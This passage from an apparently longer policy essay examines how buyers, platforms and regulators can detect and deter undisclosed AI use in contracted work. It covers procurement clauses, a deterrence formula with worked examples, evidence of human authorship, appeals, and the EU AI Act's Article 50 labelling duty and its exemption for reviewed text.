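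The UK government's *PPN 017* (2025), a note to central government buyers, states that suppliers may use AI when they bid for contracts. It gives buyers sample questions about AI use in the bid and in the service itself. Buyers should not score the answers, although they may write and score other questions of their own. Leaving the answers unscored seems sensible, because a firm that loses points for disclosing AI use has a reason to lie about it. But a firm can easily leave an unscored answer incomplete, and the note sets no penalty for doing so.

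The US rules are still unsettled. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have made contractors disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used on it. After industry objected, the GSA issued a revision in June that would apply only where a large language model processes government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described the revision on 20 July, when it was still a proposal. The GSA mainly wants to protect its data, so the clause would be an indirect way of finding out who wrote a report.

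| Country | What the supplier discloses | What the buyer does with it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI systems, purpose, extent, data and oversight | Approves or refuses the use | In the panel's order forms |
| UK | Whether AI helped write the bid or forms part of the service | Uses it as background and for further checks | Guidance since November 2023, updated February 2025; questions optional |
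| US | All AI systems used (March draft) | Keeps a record and checks compliance | Revised proposal, July 2026 |

### Subcontractors, records and remedies

A vendor's promise offers little protection unless its subcontractors have made the same promise. *Schedule 6* makes the consultancy responsible for the work "regardless of any use of an AI System", including in its supply chain. The consultancy must also make sure that no subcontractor uses a banned product such as DeepSeek. But the clause that bans AI altogether mentions only the consultancy, so the agency would have to rely on the rest of the contract if a subcontractor used ChatGPT.

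The record-keeping rules have a similar gap. A firm with permission to use AI must keep details of what it used and how, and hand them over promptly if the agency asks. The clause for firms without permission contains no such duty, presumably because there should be nothing to record. An agency that bans AI may therefore find it harder to check a firm's AI use than one that allows it, unless it has general audit rights. By default, firms on the panel don't have to deliver the internal working papers that laws or professional standards require them to keep.

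Buyers who want more protection can ask for a warranty of human authorship, a promise that a person produced the work. If the promise is false, the buyer normally has a claim without proving that anyone meant to deceive. An indemnity goes further, because the seller agrees to cover the buyer's resulting losses, such as a refund to the buyer's own customer. The AI clauses in *Schedule 6* contain neither. Warranties and indemnities are more useful against a consultancy with insurance than against a crowdworker, who could not pay to retrain a model.

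AI providers' terms may forbid customers to train rival models on a chatbot's output. A contractor who pasted ChatGPT's answers into a project for one of OpenAI's competitors could then break an agreement with OpenAI as well as the one with the data vendor. The competitor never accepted OpenAI's terms, but it would probably want the vendor to indemnify it against the costs of any dispute.

Withholding money is usually easier than recovering it. The Department of Finance encourages agencies to pay in stages as the consultancy completes agreed parts of the work. An agency could hold back the last payment until someone had looked up every reference. That check would have exposed the invented books Deloitte cited before publication.

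Publishing contracts show how little a ban achieves without a check. Both contracts behind Ilona Andrews's withdrawn cover banned generative AI.

### When a penalty deters

A worker who cares only about money will avoid using AI if

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from using AI

In the earlier example, a chatbot cuts the time needed to write a $1 summary from four minutes to one, and the three minutes saved are worth $0.75. If the worker risks only the $1 payment, the buyer has to catch more than 75% of AI use to deter it. If the worker would also lose a platform account worth $2,000 in future work, catching about 0.04% is enough.

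The risk of being rejected for using ChatGPT on Prolific seems to be very low. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues studied, researchers rejected 0.4% of submissions made with ChatGPT and 0.3% of the others. Since honest workers also face some rejections, only the difference of about 0.1 percentage points can deter anyone, and it may be due to chance. On a $1 task, this added risk costs a worker an average of a tenth of a cent, while using ChatGPT gains them $0.75. At that rate, each rejection would have to cost more than $750 to deter workers.

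Yet the same workers used ChatGPT on only 1% of their submissions. Fear of losing a payment can't be the main reason. Many probably think using it would be cheating, and a chatbot saves little or no time on a short questionnaire. Surveys may need less deterrence than the formula implies, while long writing tasks need more.

Platforms could make up for weak detection with harsher penalties, but honest workers would sometimes be penalized too. If a test wrongly flags 2.4% of human work and a single flag ends an account worth $2,000, an honest worker can expect to lose $48 for every $1 task. The expected loss falls to $2 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is still more than the task pays, and to $0.20 at 0.01%. A platform that bans people therefore needs either a test with an extremely low false-positive rate or a second check that reverses most of the mistakes.

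Experts have more to lose than crowdworkers, but also more to gain. Suppose a vendor pays $1,000 for a rubric that takes ten hours, and a chatbot reduces the work to one hour, saving the expert nine hours worth $900. If the project has another 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, removal from the project costs the expert $4,000, and the vendor has to catch 22.5% of cases to deter chatbot use. If only 16 hours remain, it has to catch 56%. These figures leave out the fee for the rubric itself, which the vendor could also refuse to pay.

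The formula works badly for companies, because the person who saves time is often not the one who pays. Deloitte's staff may have saved a few hours by having an AI complete the citations, but the firm gave up A$97,587.11. Even a 5% chance of that loss, an expected cost of about A$4,900, would probably have outweighed the saving. But the staff didn't expect to pay the money themselves, and they may not have thought of formatting footnotes as a risk.

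The threat of losing future contracts is stronger, and it gives a firm's managers a reason to supervise their staff. In December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Officials also asked other departments whether they had concerns about the firm.

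### Accounts that workers can replace

A banned worker loses the $2,000 only if they can't come back. In the trade in verified accounts described earlier, one seller asked for a total of $150. If a banned worker could buy a working account at that price, removal would cost them $150 plus some lost time.

| What the worker loses if caught | Detection rate needed | Expected loss at 0.1% detection |
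|---|---|---|
| The $1 payment | 75% | $0.001 |
| $150 for a replacement account | 0.5% | $0.15 |
| $2,000 of future work | 0.04% | $2.00 |

At a detection rate of 0.1%, the threat of a permanent ban outweighs the $0.75 gain, but the threat of having to buy another account doesn't. Losing one account matters even less to someone who runs dozens. When a worker rents an account, the ban also affects its owner, who may not have known about the AI use.

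A platform can repeat its identity checks at random times, so that a bought account soon becomes useless. It can also withhold some pay for a month. With $200 at stake, the detection rate needed is about 0.4%, and the worker can't recover that money by buying a new account. But many of these workers need their pay right away, and a platform that bans someone by mistake would be keeping wages the person had earned.

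### Proving that a person did the work

An accused worker can offer evidence of how the work developed. Saved drafts show what changed between one version and the next. The version history in an online document also shows roughly when each passage was added, so a finished page that was added all at once stands out. A screen recording also shows which websites and programs the worker had open.

None of this is conclusive, since a worker can still retype a chatbot's answer from another screen. But copying convincingly takes time. If it takes two of the three minutes saved on the $1 summary, the worker's gain from using AI falls from $0.75 to $0.25, and a 25% chance of being caught and losing the payment is enough to deter them, instead of 75%. A buyer who asks for drafts can therefore discourage AI use even though some workers will fake them.

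Workers would find it harder to show that their ratings are their own, because clicking on a choice leaves no drafts. A worker could write a short reason for each choice when making it, and a reviewer could compare that reason with the two replies. But a chatbot can also produce reasons, and writing them would slow honest workers down.

Recording a screen can capture private messages, passwords and medical details. Some annotators already work under surveillance. According to AlgorithmWatch, Outlier times its workers on screen with Hubstaff software, which they pause to go to the toilet. On some projects, a recording would also invade other people's privacy. On Project Lily, for example, it would create another copy of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

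A contract can limit how intrusive the recording is. The software could record only the window in which the worker does the task and store the file on the worker's own computer. The buyer would see the file only in a dispute, and the worker could delete it once the deadline for complaints had passed. For projects that involve users' private data, the vendor would have to keep the file on its own secure system instead.

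A conversation is often a less intrusive check. When suppliers have used AI to write their bids, *PPN 017* suggests clarification questions, presentations or site visits to find out whether they can do the work. A vendor could ask someone who spent ten hours on a rubric why it contains a particular criterion. The answer would show whether the person understands the work, which matters more to some buyers than who typed it. It can't prove they wrote it, and this kind of check may be unfair to people who express themselves better in writing.

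Evidence helps only if someone agrees to consider it. A novelist had drafts of *Wild Horse Country* to offer as evidence, but her agent dropped the book anyway. A contract could state in advance what records a worker should keep and what the buyer will accept as an answer to an accusation.

### Appeals

A data worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had spent about three days comparing pairs of AI replies for Outlier and earned roughly $20 to $30. While the worker was waiting to be paid, the company emailed to allege a policy breach and suspended the account. The worker asked about it, got no proper response and received no money. We don't know whether the alleged breach was AI use, or whether the company was right, but workers who don't know what they are accused of can't produce the evidence to contest it.

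A vendor could name the task it suspects and invite the worker to send drafts, explain the answer or do a similar task live, without revealing which phrase or timing aroused suspicion. Vendors have a reason to withhold those details, since workers could learn from them what to hide.

Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal, because the first reviewer may be reluctant to admit a mistake. In the earlier example, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the honest worker's expected loss would fall from $2 to $0.20 per task if appeals reversed nine in ten wrongful bans, not counting the time lost during the appeal. Scale AI's list of nearly 1,000 contractors banned by mistake suggests that a large vendor would have many appeals to hear.

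### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made some disclosure a legal duty. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission (2026) explained it in guidelines that July. Two of its duties could leave a record that AI produced a text:

- Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.
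- People and organisations that use AI professionally must label text that AI has generated or altered if it is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". This duty had no grace period. It also covers text that someone generated before 2 August but published on or after that date.

Most of the hidden AI use described so far falls outside the labelling duty, because nobody publishes the work. The European Commission gives a consultant's compliance advice to a client as an example of text that needs no label. Survey answers and the example answers that annotators write also go straight to a buyer. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty to mark output doesn't cover "a short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters", so it probably doesn't cover most ratings.

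Article 50 also requires AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but only when the AI communicates with them directly and not "through a human intermediary". The duty covers a customer who chats with a company's AI, but not one who hears an employee read the AI's answers aloud.

Published commissioned work is more likely to need a label. The Commission counts public administration among matters of public interest, so a report like Deloitte's would have fallen within the rule's scope if an EU government had published it after August 2026.

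A freelance article is a more difficult case. The law places the duty on the "deployer", whoever has authority over the use of the AI. A newspaper remains the deployer when a freelancer uses AI on its behalf and under its control. But if the freelancer uses a chatbot without telling the newspaper, the freelancer appears to be the deployer, since freelance work counts as professional use. Only the freelancer then knows that the article needs a label, but the newspaper controls the page.

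National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone may complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, it is the lower of the two. If the small-business limit applies to a freelancer who earns €40,000 a year, the most they could pay is €1,200.

### The exemption for reviewed text

A publisher doesn't have to label AI text that a person has reviewed or an editor has had control over, as long as a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's guidelines list newspapers, research centres and listed companies among those that could qualify. The public should be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

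The case for this exemption is close to the accountability view. Newspaper readers mainly need someone to check the facts and correct any mistakes, and an editor can do that whether the first draft came from a reporter or a chatbot. If all text produced with AI needed a label, carefully checked articles would carry it as well as unchecked ones, and readers would learn little from it. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to check AI text. Schilke and Reimann found that people have less trust in those who disclose AI use, so publishers have a reason to avoid the label, and to do that they have to pay for a proper review.

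On paper, the guidelines don't allow a publisher to claim the exemption by having someone glance at the text. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance of the text, and at least check the facts. It is not enough to correct the grammar, have an editorial policy, use another AI as the reviewer, or approve the text without engaging with it. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies.

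A nominal review may often go unnoticed. Readers can see who is responsible for a publication but not how long anyone spent on an article. They are likely to complain only if they find a mistake, and most of the apparently AI-generated articles checked in the audit of American newspapers had none. People can also be careless with work they are responsible for, as *Lacey v. State Farm* showed.

Even after a careful review, readers and developers have no record of whether AI wrote the text. A developer that collects newspaper articles as examples of human writing will find no label on AI-generated articles that are exempt from disclosure. It would have to rely on the AI provider's machine-readable mark, which thorough editing may have removed. The exemption can therefore work well for readers but not for people who need to know whether a person wrote the text.

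Authorities could make review in name only riskier by asking publishers, at random, who checked an article, which facts they looked up and what they changed. Publishers can already sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission will then focus on whether they follow the code. Those that don't sign can expect more requests for information. The guidelines don't require a published log of each review, but an editor who had checked the text could easily produce one.
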